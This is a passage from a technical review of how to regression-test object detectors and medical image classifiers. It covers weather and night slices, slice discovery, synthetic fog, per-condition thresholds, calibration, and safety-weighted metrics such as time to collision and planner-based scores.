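Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then tested them, with no further training, on ACDC, a collection of road scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night. The table gives average precision at an IoU cutoff of 0.5 for YOLO11m, the detector with the best clear-weather score, with the number of labelled objects in brackets:

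| Class | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.831 (39,711) | 0.826 (2,134) | 0.784 (7,197) | 0.835 (2,371) | 0.652 (2,000) |
| Person | 0.639 (4,242) | 0.573 (238) | 0.488 (1,826) | 0.575 (778) | 0.418 (829) |
| Bus | 0.623 (754) | 0.693 (23) | 0.299 (200) | 0.260 (68) | 0.139 (57) |
| Truck | 0.634 (2,205) | 0.659 (401) | 0.499 (553) | 0.392 (173) | 0.057 (22) |
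| Mean | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.317 |

Night was the worst condition for all five detectors, which lost 50% to 63% of their mAP. In fog, they lost at most 3% overall, but 9% to 13% on pedestrians.

Scores for the smallest cells need cautious reading. YOLO11m found 5 of the 22 trucks at night. The 79 buses and trucks at night account for 73% of its fall in mAP between clear weather and night. Mahin and colleagues conclude that buses are the class most sensitive to weather, but there are too few objects to establish that ranking. The bus score also rises in fog. Since fog does not make buses easier to see, the rise must come from chance or some other difference between the two datasets, and the same difference could explain part of the losses. ACDC pairs its scenes with views of the same places in normal conditions, so testing on labelled versions of those views would separate the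 effect of the weather from that of the dataset.

Comparing one slice with another can also mislead when they contain different objects. *DinoRADE* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) tested a radar-camera detector on K-Radar, a dataset covering seven weather conditions. The detector's mAP was 29.0% in normal weather and 71.9% in heavy snow. The heavy-snow test images contain only sedans and large vehicles, whereas the normal-weather ones also contain pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles, which are much harder to detect. For sedans alone, average precision was lower in heavy snow (66.4%) than in normal weather (71.5%). A regression test avoids this problem if it compares the reference and candidate models within the same slice, because both are then tested on the same objects.

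An attribute may also describe the weather but not its effect on the camera image. The label "heavy snow", for example, doesn't indicate whether the lens was clear or covered. Leitgeb and colleagues estimate that rain, fog, sleet or snow blocked part or all of the camera's view in about 17,000 of K-Radar's 35,000 frames.

Software can sometimes infer an attribute that nobody recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, which predicts attributes such as age group or image quality from a medical image and uses a small set of images with real metadata to correct the predicted probabilities. On photographs of the retina, most of the benefit came from increasing that set from 2% to 5% of the data. CAPRA's groups matched the recorded attribute most closely tied to errors for 83% of these photographs. On chest X-rays the figure was 71%, about the same as for plain clustering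 (72%).

Wrong tags make a loss look smaller. Suppose 80% of the pedestrians that software tags as "night in rain" are tagged correctly. If the candidate loses 15 points of recall in real night rain and gains 2 points elsewhere, recall on the tagged slice falls by only 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 2 = 11.6 points.

### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis starts from possible harm, before anyone looks at the data. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, ranks conditions for pedestrian detection by a weight proportional to

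severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Severity is the harm a miss could cause, and exposure is how plausible the condition is where the car will drive. Detectability is how easily the model should handle the condition. Overreliance is the risk that a good average score leads people to trust the model too much.

Hüger asked a language model for candidate conditions and shortened the list by hand. Pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles received the highest weight, 0.23, followed by night (0.19), small or distant pedestrians (0.15), glare (0.11), crowds (0.08) and motion blur (0.05). A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights that apply to it, so a frame showing a crowd with small pedestrians partly hidden by vehicles scores 0.46.

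Hüger then scored 1,000 frames from a public driving dataset and selected the 200 riskiest. A detector missed at least one pedestrian in a listed condition in 98.5% of them, compared with 34.0% of 200 random frames. Most of that difference follows from how misses were counted. Only 366 of the 1,000 frames had a risk score above zero, and misses in the other frames didn't count, so a random sample could be expected to reach at most about 37%. The detector also missed about 95% of the pedestrians in the random sample. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well the weights pick out the most dangerous frames.

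More usefully, listing the conditions in advance exposes gaps in the data. Night has the second-highest weight, but only two of the 1,000 frames were tagged as night and three as glare. Hüger's rule for such slices is to report the measured result and state that there is too little data. Hüger departs from this reasoning by giving glare and blur lower weights partly because they were uncommon in the sample, since a condition can be rare in a dataset but common on the road.

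Hüger also tagged frames with small or partly hidden pedestrians using a detector's predicted boxes, so a pedestrian the detector missed completely could not count toward either tag. Using the annotators' boxes would avoid this.

A hazard list includes only the conditions its writers can imagine. Engineers will think of night and rain, but few would have predicted that a pneumothorax classifier would depend on chest drains.

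### Automatic discovery

*Slice discovery* has an algorithm group similar images, after which people examine the groups where the model does badly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced one such method, and Bissoto and colleagues used a simplified version in their 2025 study of chest X-rays and skin lesions. The simplified version works like this:

1. Run each validation image through CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. A standard compression step then shortens the lists.
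2. Record the tested classifier's output for each image, such as a probability of 0.8 that the heart is enlarged.
3. Fit a *mixture model* with 15 groups. Each group has a size, a typical CLIP list with some spread around it, and a typical classifier output. The program adjusts these values until the groups describe the images as well as possible.
4. Assign each test image to the group that suits it best, and use the labels to compute accuracy in each group.
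5. Examine the images in the worst groups to see what they have in common.

How well an image suits a group is

group size × fit of the CLIP list × (fit of the classifier output)^γ

The exponent γ sets how much the classifier's output counts. Suppose two groups are equally large, and an image's appearance fits group A three times as well as group B, but its classifier output fits B 1.2 times as well as A. With γ = 1, the image goes to A. With γ = 10, the factor favoring B becomes 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2, which exceeds 3, so the image goes to B. A high γ therefore brings out differences in performance between groups, but the images within each group look less alike. Bissoto and colleagues stopped raising γ just before the groups became sharply more mixed, at γ = 10 for the X-rays and γ = 50 for the skin lesions.

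The original Domino also uses the true labels in step 3, which helps it form groups with one type of error, such as false alarms. It then picks the best description of each group from a long list of phrases. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it in 1,235 settings, each with a weak slice known in advance. Domino identified 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

They also found that the tested classifier's own activations are a poor basis for grouping when a slice is rare. This disadvantage was much smaller when the weakness came from a spurious correlation. A network that relies on chest drains, for example, has to represent them internally, but it may have no representation of a rare condition it never learned to recognize.

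In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) compared the metadata inside and outside each of 15 discovered groups of chest X-rays. The direction of the X-ray beam and the choice of a frontal or side view explained more of the grouping than sex, age or race did. Accuracy at detecting an enlarged heart ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, and from 80% to 94% across groups defined by metadata.

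In the worst group, the classifier flagged almost everyone, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. The group's members mainly had high scores in common. Because the method groups images partly by score, it will tend to produce a group like this for any classifier, and such a group necessarily has high sensitivity and low specificity. About 39% of these patients had no enlarged heart, so many high scores are wrong, but the group doesn't identify a type of patient.

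Another group on which the model did poorly contained many pacemakers. Retraining with extra weight on that group raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker cases from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, however, so the gain could be due to chance. Some groups had no explanation, including two with similar metadata but accuracies of 91% and 85%.

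The groups also depend on the network used in step 1. With a medical version of CLIP, four of the 15 groups were associated with lung diseases, compared with none for ordinary CLIP. *Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a standard statistical criterion to set the number of groups for a skin-lesion dataset, and the result was between 5 and 10 depending on the network. Running the search with two or more networks is a precaution that takes little extra work.

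People can also misread a group. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), 15 participants examined discovered slices. Different people explained the same slice differently, and a description that fitted most of its images did not always describe where the model failed. An engineer who suspects that a model fails on wet roads should therefore collect other images of wet roads and test the model on them. *GH-ESD* (2025) includes this kind of check in the search by proposing weaknesses and then testing them statistically. It also works on individual objects instead of whole images, which suits detectors because a model can find ten cars in a frame and miss a cyclist in the same frame.

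These methods search for the weaknesses of one model at a time. To test an update, a team should form the groups once and score both models on them, because separate searches would produce groups that don't correspond. The team could also replace the classifier's output in step 2 with a record of whether each case is a negative flip. Groups chosen for having many flips will look bad partly by luck, so the final comparison needs images not used in the search.

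### Synthetic degradation

Editing software can turn one clear image into many foggy or dark ones. The scene stays the same, so the original labels still apply and any change in the detector's output comes from the edit.

The most detailed use of this idea is by Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*. They edited 7,481 road images from KITTI, a public driving dataset, to add fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine levels from 0 to 1. At fog level s, the share of light that reaches the camera from an object d metres away is

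exp(−0.06 × s × d)

At level 0.5, 55% of the light from a car 20 metres away gets through, but only 22% from a car at 50 metres.

Li and colleagues varied up to three factors at a time, never combining rain with falling snow, which gave 4,201 settings. They ran three vehicle detectors in each setting, and a detector passed if its F1 was at least 0.65. A detector's *capability boundary* is the line between the settings where it passes and those where it fails.

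| Detector | F1 in clear weather | F1 at fog 0.5, low light 1.0 | Settings passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

In medium fog with the strongest darkening, the detector with the best clear-weather score was the only one to fail.

Testing every combination of three factors at nine levels each takes 729 runs per detector. To avoid most of these runs, Li and colleagues used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates F1 at untested settings from nearby results and attaches an uncertainty to each estimate. After each run, the program picks the setting whose result should most reduce uncertainty about which other settings pass. It stopped after 69 runs on average. In 188 of 190 trials, it wrongly passed at most 5% of the failing settings and wrongly failed at most 5% of the passing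 ones. In the other two trials, the detector failed at only six and thirteen settings, and the program missed one of them each time. Such a search is therefore most likely to miss failures confined to a small region.

### Reusing an old model's list of weak spots

Li and colleagues also tested using one detector's map in place of another's. On settings between the grid points, a detector's own map gave the wrong answer 0.95% of the time, compared with 34.50% for another detector's map.

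Much of the error comes from differences in overall quality, so it does not by itself rule out reusing an old model's weak spots after an update. RT-DETR-L exceeds the 0.65 requirement by only 0.049 in clear weather, so it fails at almost all settings, and its map of failures is a poor guide to where better detectors fail. The other two detectors are closer in quality and disagree at 797 of the 4,201 settings (19%).

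If Faster R-CNN were the reference model and YOLO11s the candidate, the candidate would pass 769 settings that the reference fails, and fail 28 that the reference passes. The old map of failures would mostly be too pessimistic, but it would not include the 28 new failures, which are what a regression test is meant to find. If the models swapped roles, there would be 769 new failures, about a quarter of the settings that YOLO11s passed.

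These detectors have different architectures, whereas a reference and a candidate are often versions of the same network. Versions of one network should be more alike, so 34.50% probably overstates the error for a typical update, but Li and colleagues did not measure how much more alike they are. Near the boundary, even a small change can turn a pass into a fail. In the medium-fog, low-light setting, the three detectors' scores are within 0.024 of one another. D'Amour and colleagues found differences of a similar size on some corrupted images between networks that differed only in their random seed.

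The reference model's map can still reduce the number of runs needed to test a candidate. Li and colleagues pooled the detectors' results into one shared map, which they shifted up or down for each detector. With the same total number of runs, the error fell from 34.50% to 12.32%, and with three times as many runs, it fell to 5.22%. The shift can correct for a candidate that is slightly better or worse everywhere, but not for one that has improved in fog and got worse in the dark. A sensible plan is to test the candidate first near the old boundary, then at settings scattered across the region the reference passed.

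### Synthetic and real fog

Real fog in ACDC reduced detectors' mAP by at most 3% of its value, whereas Li and colleagues' strongest edits pushed detectors below their requirement. These results don't conflict, because the images, objects and measures differ. However, a fog level of 0.5 doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of fog on a real road. The strongest setting also includes cars that nobody could see. Less than 1% of the light from a car 80 metres away gets through, but the car keeps its label, so failing to detect it counts as a miss.

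Darkening a daytime image is even less realistic, because it doesn't add headlights, reflections or low-light camera noise. A darkened image therefore can't reveal int8 clipping caused by bright headlights.

Li and colleagues leave open whether their boundaries apply to natural weather on a new route. A team can check its own edits by running both models on a smaller set of real foggy images. If the candidate does better on the edited images but the reference does clearly better on the real ones, the team should rely on the real ones. Edited copies also don't add new pedestrians, clothes, poses or streets, however many kinds of fog they show.

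### Combinations of conditions

Some failures appear only when conditions combine, so testing each condition separately would miss them. In one KITTI frame, YOLO11s passed with fog alone at 0.25 and with low light alone at 0.25. With both, it found one of four vehicles, and F1 fell to 0.40.

But each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations. Four kinds of lighting, five of weather, three distances, three degrees of occlusion and four road types make 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 720 slices. If a test set of 10,000 pedestrians were spread evenly over them, each would contain about 14. Real data are far less even. Leitgeb and colleagues tested five object classes in K-Radar's seven weather conditions, but 16 of the 35 combinations have no test objects, and three of the seven conditions have no pedestrians.

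Taking the attributes two at a time is more manageable. The same five attributes produce 143 pairs of values, such as "night and rain" or "rain and distant", and each pedestrian counts towards ten of them. The hazard list can then supply a few combinations of three or more values that are worth collecting data for, such as a partly hidden pedestrian at night in rain. For medical images, CAPRA examines one attribute at a time, which keeps the groups large but can miss a weakness that depends on two attributes together.

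### Why past failures are not enough

Many teams keep a suite of images on which earlier models failed and rerun it for each release. The suite is good for detecting old faults that have returned, but it can't reveal a new kind of failure because it contains only kinds that someone has already seen.

The problem is worse if the suite consists of the current reference model's mistakes. Such a suite can't contain any negative flips, because the reference gets those cases right. In the running example, the reference misses 40 of the 200 pedestrians at night in rain. The candidate finds 10 of those 40 but misses 40 others that the reference found. Recall therefore rises from 0% to 25% on a suite made of the reference's 40 misses, but falls from 80% to 65% over all 200 pedestrians.

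A test suite built from one model's mistakes will nearly always make its replacement look better, even when the two models are equally good. This happens because retraining with a different seed changes which borderline cases a model gets wrong.

The suite therefore needs a broad sample of cases that the reference handles correctly, including easy ones, because int8 clipping, for example, can affect images that the floating-point model handled well. Slice discovery should also run again on each candidate's errors, not just on the reference's. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that even then, a search that finds nothing can give a false sense of security, and they advise continuing to test on accurately labelled, representative data.

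## Measuring errors by their consequences

Within each slice, average precision (AP) covers every threshold, but a deployed car uses only one. AP also counts all pedestrians equally, as the flip rate does, even though some misses are far more dangerous than others.

### How AP can hide a loss at the threshold in use

Suppose a fog slice contains eight pedestrians and the reference model returns ten boxes. The candidate model returns the same boxes but scores each one 0.15 lower, which might happen if fog weakens the signals inside a retrained or quantized network.

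| Box | Real pedestrian? | Reference score | Candidate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| 2 | yes | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 3 | yes | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 4 | no | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 5 | yes | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 6 | yes | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 7 | yes | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | no | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 9 | yes | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 10 | no | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Both models rank the boxes in the same order, so AP in fog is 0.78 for both. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the reference misses two of the eight pedestrians and the candidate misses four, while false alarms fall from two to one.

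With a threshold of 0.35, the candidate would produce exactly the same results as the reference in fog. The car would have to detect fog and use that threshold only then, because using it everywhere would add false alarms on clear days.

AP can also overstate an improvement. If an update improves the ranking of boxes that score below 0.5, AP rises even though the car ignores those boxes.

Comparing AP with the miss count at the deployed threshold helps identify the cause of a loss. If misses rise and AP holds steady, the scores have probably shifted, and a new threshold may be enough. If both get worse, the model distinguishes pedestrians from background less well, and a new threshold can reduce misses only by adding false alarms.

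### A threshold for each kind of weather

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, kept a detector unchanged and chose a separate threshold for each weather condition to limit the share of objects it missed. For each condition, they took n labelled images and picked the highest threshold τ that satisfied

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

R(τ) is the share of objects missed at threshold τ, averaged over the n images, and α is the largest tolerable share. The term 1/(n + 1) allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. With α = 20%, R(τ) can be at most 19.2% for 100 images and 16% for 20 images, and no threshold qualifies for three images.

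The rule keeps the expected share of objects missed in a new image from the same condition below α, but it doesn't limit the share missed in any particular image. It also weights images equally, so missing the only pedestrian in one image counts as much as missing all ten in another.

On DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs in bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog, above the 20% limit. Separate thresholds kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4% in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On BDD100K, a threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds met the limit again, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far too many for a car to act on. The detector gave no usable box to 11% to 18% of objects, so no threshold could have met a 10% limit in those conditions.

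Taylor and colleagues therefore propose weighting misses against false alarms instead. The user chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss, and the software minimizes λ × misses + false alarms. Weather-specific thresholds made almost no difference to this total, which was 0.98 to 1.03 times that of a single threshold. Both findings can be true, because a single threshold can come close to the lowest total overall and still miss too many objects in fog. A regression test should report misses and false alarms separately for each condition, since the total can stay the same while one rises and the other falls.

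### Confidence calibration in each slice

Clinicians and downstream software often treat a score as a probability, so confidence calibration matters to them. The usual summary of it, the *expected calibration error*, sorts the boxes into score bands and averages the gaps between the scores and the share of boxes that are real:

error = sum over bands of (share of boxes in the band) × |share that are real − average score|

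Calibration errors in different slices can cancel out. Suppose 1,000 boxes all score about 0.70, with 900 from clear days and 100 from fog. If 72% of the clear-day boxes and 52% of the fog boxes are real, then 700 of the 1,000 are real and the overall calibration looks perfect, even though the fog scores are 18 points too high.

Taylor and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction. They trained a second model to turn the detector's output into probabilities, and its average calibration error on BDD100K was only 0.11 percentage points. But in DAWN's fog images, 17% of the boxes it gave a probability near 9.1% were real detections. The software keeps a box if its probability is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is 9.1% for λ = 10. With that cutoff, it would discard some boxes in fog that were worth keeping.

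Calibration can reveal a score shift that leaves AP and AUC unchanged, so it is a useful addition to a test of an int8 candidate. But a classifier that gives every patient a 1% chance of a disease that 1% of them have is perfectly calibrated, even though it can't distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. A detector's calibration is measured only on the boxes it returns, so a pedestrian it returns no box for doesn't affect the result. Calibration also depends on how common the disease or object is in the slice, so the reference and candidate need to be compared on the same cases.

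### Misses by distance and time to collision

The simplest way to account for danger on the road is to compute the miss rate separately for each range of distances. Suppose the reference model misses 4 of 100 pedestrians within 20 metres and 40 of 100 beyond 60 metres, while the candidate misses 8 and 30, respectively. The candidate misses fewer pedestrians in total (38 instead of 44) but twice as many within 20 metres.

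*The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception system is safe, gives missed detections within 20 metres as an example of a category to examine separately. The right distance depends on speed. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay needs about 20 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 73 metres from 100 km/h.

*Time to collision* includes speed directly:

time to collision = distance / closing speed

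A car travelling at 15 m/s would reach a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead in 2 seconds, but would take 15 seconds to reach a vehicle at the same distance moving in the same direction at 13 m/s. A team can account for this difference by reporting, for example, the miss rate among objects the car would reach in less than 2 seconds.

This formula assumes that speeds stay constant. If the vehicle ahead is moving at the same speed as the car, the time to collision is infinite, even if that vehicle has just begun to brake hard. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead estimate how hard the car would have to brake. For an object moving at constant speed, the required deceleration is

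(closing speed)² / (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car must brake firmly, at 4.4 m/s², to stop for the pedestrian 30 metres ahead. If the detector first detects the pedestrian one second later, at 15 metres, the car must brake at 10.7 m/s², which exceeds the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the physical limit. For missed objects, they also include the object's own acceleration.

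They applied this to three detection systems on two driving datasets and found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for concern. Among missed objects that required braking harder than 3 m/s², 32% had a time to collision above 4 seconds, so a test that flagged only short times to collision would have overlooked them.

However, their filter for possible collisions does not account for lanes. About 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical in one dataset were outside the ego vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Many of the dangers that time to collision supposedly fails to capture may therefore not be real. The method is useful for choosing which errors to inspect, as Kaul and colleagues recommend.

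They also measure the severity of false alarms by multiplying the average braking an imaginary object would require by how long it persists. One such object lasted 12 seconds and required average braking of 1.46 m/s², for a needless speed loss of 17.5 m/s. The system with the fewest false alarms had by far the smallest total needless speed loss for cars in that dataset, but it had the most critical misses, 919 compared with 696 for the system that had the fewest misses. A score that combined the two kinds of error would hide this trade-off.

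### How far away detection is reliable

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, summarize a detector by the farthest distance at which it is reliable. For each video frame, they multiply the box's IoU by its confidence score to get a quality value y, then define

reliable distance = the largest x for which P(y > quality threshold) > probability threshold

To estimate the probability, they fit a smooth curve to y against distance, estimate the scatter around it, and assume the scatter is normally distributed. Suppose the quality threshold is 0.5 and the scatter has a standard deviation of 0.1. If y averages 0.60 at 60 metres, it exceeds the threshold 84% of the time. If it averages 0.45 at 80 metres, it does so 31% of the time. With a probability threshold of 50%, the reliable distance is between 60 and 80 metres, where the average falls to 0.5.

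*Perception Characteristics Distance* used footage of a red car and a dummy pedestrian on a test track, filmed by day and night and in artificial rain, and averaged the reliable distance over many pairs of thresholds. This average largely agreed with AP in 11 of 16 experiments. The clearest disagreement in the full results is for the pedestrian on a rainy night. Two detectors, Grounding DINO and GLIP, both had an AP of 0.190 at an IoU cutoff of 0.5, but the average reliable distance was 14.1 metres for Grounding DINO and 24.2 metres for GLIP.

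Much of this difference may come from the level of the scores, which affects y directly but affects AP only through ranking. This sensitivity to score level makes comparisons between unrelated detectors somewhat unfair, because one may give higher scores than another. It is an advantage when comparing a reference and a candidate that use the same threshold in the same car, because the metric will reflect a drop in the candidate's scores in rain.

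The metric has two weaknesses. First, if detection fails at 30 metres and recovers at 50, the formula still returns at least 50 metres, so testers should check for gaps at closer range. Second, when the probability threshold is below 50%, more erratic scores make the reliable distance longer because they exceed the quality threshold by chance more often. Jiang and colleagues recommend low thresholds for emergency braking, where early detection matters most. Combining a higher probability threshold with a low quality threshold would keep erratic scores from lengthening the reliable distance.

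### Missed frames in a row

A car's tracking software stores recent detections, so it can usually keep tracking an object through a single missed frame. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

Recall doesn't distinguish scattered misses from consecutive ones. Suppose a pedestrian is visible for 50 frames and each model misses 10 of them. Recall is 80% for both, but the reference misses every fifth frame and the candidate misses ten in a row. *Following the Flow* (2026), a work on detecting small moving objects, measures this as

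longest interruption = most consecutive missed frames / frames in which the object is present

The interruption lasts 2% of the time the object is visible for the reference model and 20% for the candidate. A safety assessment should also give the interruption in seconds, because 20% is 0.3 seconds for an object visible for 1.5 seconds and 4 seconds for one visible for 20 seconds. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) instead counts an error as persistent if it occurs in at least 10 of the 15 frames in a half-second window.

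Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a driving simulator to test the effect of interruptions in detection. They replaced the perception system with perfect information, then hid objects at random. When the simulated car followed another vehicle to a red light, detecting that vehicle more often reduced collisions only until it was detected in about 75% of frames. The length of the interruptions mattered much more.

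A second scenario shows that even very brief failures can be dangerous. The system detected a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame but sometimes lost track of the person and treated them as a new object. When this happened often, the software couldn't estimate the pedestrian's speed and didn't brake. Counting missed frames would not have revealed this problem, so a team needs to test the detector together with the tracker, at least for people crossing the road.

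### Planner-based scores

Distance and time to collision are rules of thumb for whether an error matters. A more direct approach is to run the car's *planner*, the software that chooses its path, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the results. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to predict where a car will be over the next few seconds, as a probability for each square of a grid. Their score, PKL, adds up the difference between the two predictions at each future time:

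PKL = sum over times and squares of P × log(P/Q)

P is the probability of a square given the true objects, and Q is its probability given the detected ones. If detection is perfect, PKL is 0.

In a simplified example, the grid has only two options, stopping and driving on. Given the true objects, the planner gives stopping a probability of 90%. If the detector misses a distant parked car and that probability falls to 88%, PKL is 0.002. If it misses a pedestrian in the road and the probability falls to 10%, PKL is 1.76, almost 900 times as much.

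The network was not given the importance of each object, but PKL was still worse when the missed vehicles were close or fast. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with the accuracy of each box's position, size, heading and speed, hardly changed. Philion and colleagues also showed people pairs of error patterns that the two scores ranked differently and asked which was more dangerous. The answers matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. This is modest support for PKL, because the respondents were untrained online workers, some of them appeared to misunderstand the task, and the study measured their opinions rather than what happens on the road.

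### Comparing the scores with driving outcomes

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, made the most direct comparison. They put 16 detectors, one at a time, into the same simulated car and drove it along 36 busy urban routes. They then calculated how closely each score, computed from the logs, tracked the number of collisions and an overall driving score that also covers route completion and traffic violations. The table gives the strength of each correlation, ignoring its sign:

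| Detection score | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The planner-based scores had the lowest correlations with both collisions and the overall driving score. AP weighted towards nearby objects had the highest correlation with collisions, 0.955, but correlated less with the driving score than plain AP did. Schreier and colleagues suggest that the weighting favours cautious cars, which have fewer collisions but complete less of the route.

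This is serious evidence against relying on planner-based scores alone, but it doesn't refute PKL, which the study did not test. The study measured how many metres the planned path moved, and a harmless swerve can move the path further than a fatal failure to brake. All the results come from one planner. With 16 detectors, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.903 runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, so the advantage of distance weighting could be due to chance. The 16 included half-trained models, so the correlations are less informative about comparisons between two versions of a mature detector.

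*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for a score that needs no planner. The score checks whether a predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car, and whether the box is too far away. For a truck 20 metres away, it penalises a box at 25 metres but not one at 16 metres, because braking early is safer than braking late. Combined with NDS, the score had a correlation of 0.925 with simulated collision rates, compared with 0.806 for NDS alone and 0.699 for mAP.

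They also retrained a driving system with extra weight on the nearest parts of each object. Its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs, while NDS fell from 52.4 to 51.5. A rule that NDS must not fall would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. However, these collisions come from checking planned paths against recorded traffic, in which other drivers can't react.

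*iPad* (2025) tested 20 versions of each of two variants of a driving system and found that versions with better collision and time-to-collision scores on recorded traffic tended to drive worse in an interactive simulation. The study covers planners rather than detectors, but the same problem affects any detection score that uses recorded traffic to infer what would have happened.

The problem with interactive simulations is that crashes are rare. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested each perception method in 465 simulated runs and recorded only two to eight preventable collisions per method, too few to rank the methods reliably. The study also counted failures to brake when needed and unnecessary hard braking, which are more frequent and more useful for comparing two versions of a model.

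### The dispute over weighting

There is a strong argument for weighting errors by their consequences, because most perception errors don't affect how a car drives, and a model that makes fewer errors in total can still be more dangerous. Philion and colleagues' worst example is a false detection directly in front of the car, which would make it stop for no reason. Plain mAP gives this error about the same weight as a false detection 30 metres behind the car.

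The main objection is that the result then depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which itself proposes a planner-based score, warns that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner, and that developers must verify the planner first. A planner that has learned to ignore cyclists will give the same path whether or not the detector finds them, so a score based on it will miss a regression in cyclist detection.

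A detector can also get a good planner-based score despite errors that would cause later software to fail. In one of the scenes that PKL rated best, the detector reported several pedestrians who weren't there, which didn't matter because the car was waiting at a traffic light. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that a robot taxi would need to detect people on the pavement accurately, and they don't propose PKL as the only measure. If a company later replaces its planner with one that responds to people on the pavement, a detector approved with the old planner may be unsafe.

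The evidence favours using both kinds of score. Unweighted recall in each slice doesn't depend on a planner, so it remains valid when the rest of the car changes. Weighted scores are better for deciding which losses to investigate first. A team that uses a planner-based score should test both models with the same frozen planner, then repeat the comparison with a second planner.

### Clinical consequences

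Screening programmes can recall only a limited number of healthy people, so medical studies often compare sensitivity at a *fixed specificity*. For a specificity of 95%, the tester sets each model's threshold so that 95% of healthy scans score below it, then measures the share of diseased scans that score above it. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a threshold that matched the first radiologist's specificity of 97.6% gave the AI a sensitivity of 68.3%, compared with 68.6% for the radiologist.

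This method gives each model a new threshold, so it can't detect a score shift at the old one. Testers should also compare the models at the threshold the hospital will use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that did well on 115,973 past mammograms. When 12 sites ran it on new patients, the data had shifted and its threshold needed adjusting.

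Sensitivity should also be broken down by disease subtype and lesion size. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial system, Transpara, on the same 117,709 breast-screening examinations. The table counts the cancers that received the highest risk score:

| Cancers | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
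| Found at screening (737) | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| Found between screenings (200) | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| All (937) | 732 (78.1%) | 778 (83.0%) |

AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928, but the whole gain at the highest risk score came from cancers radiologists had already found. The update didn't help with *interval cancers*, which appeared after a screening had found nothing and where an AI system could help most. The difference of one case among them is too small to count as a regression.

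Weighting errors by lesion size takes more thought than weighting them by a pedestrian's distance. Nearby pedestrians are more urgent and also easier to detect, but finding a tumour while it is small is harder and often helps the patient most. Giving more weight to large lesions because they are more advanced could therefore favour a model that finds cancers too late.

Teams can also weight misses by clinical urgency:

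weighted misses = sum over findings of (urgency weight × number missed)

Suppose the reference misses 4 cases of pneumothorax and 60 of degenerative changes, and the candidate misses 7 and 35. If a missed pneumothorax counts ten times as much as a missed degenerative change, the reference scores 100 and the candidate 105, so the candidate is worse. If it counts five times as much, the scores are 80 and 70, and the candidate is better. The two models tie at a weight of about 8.3.

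The choice of weight therefore determines which model scores better. Reporting the weight at which the models tie is more informative than reporting one weighted total, because clinicians can then judge whether a missed pneumothorax is more than 8.3 times as bad. They would also need to weight an untreated pneumothorax more heavily than one that already has a chest drain.

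## How many rare cases a test needs

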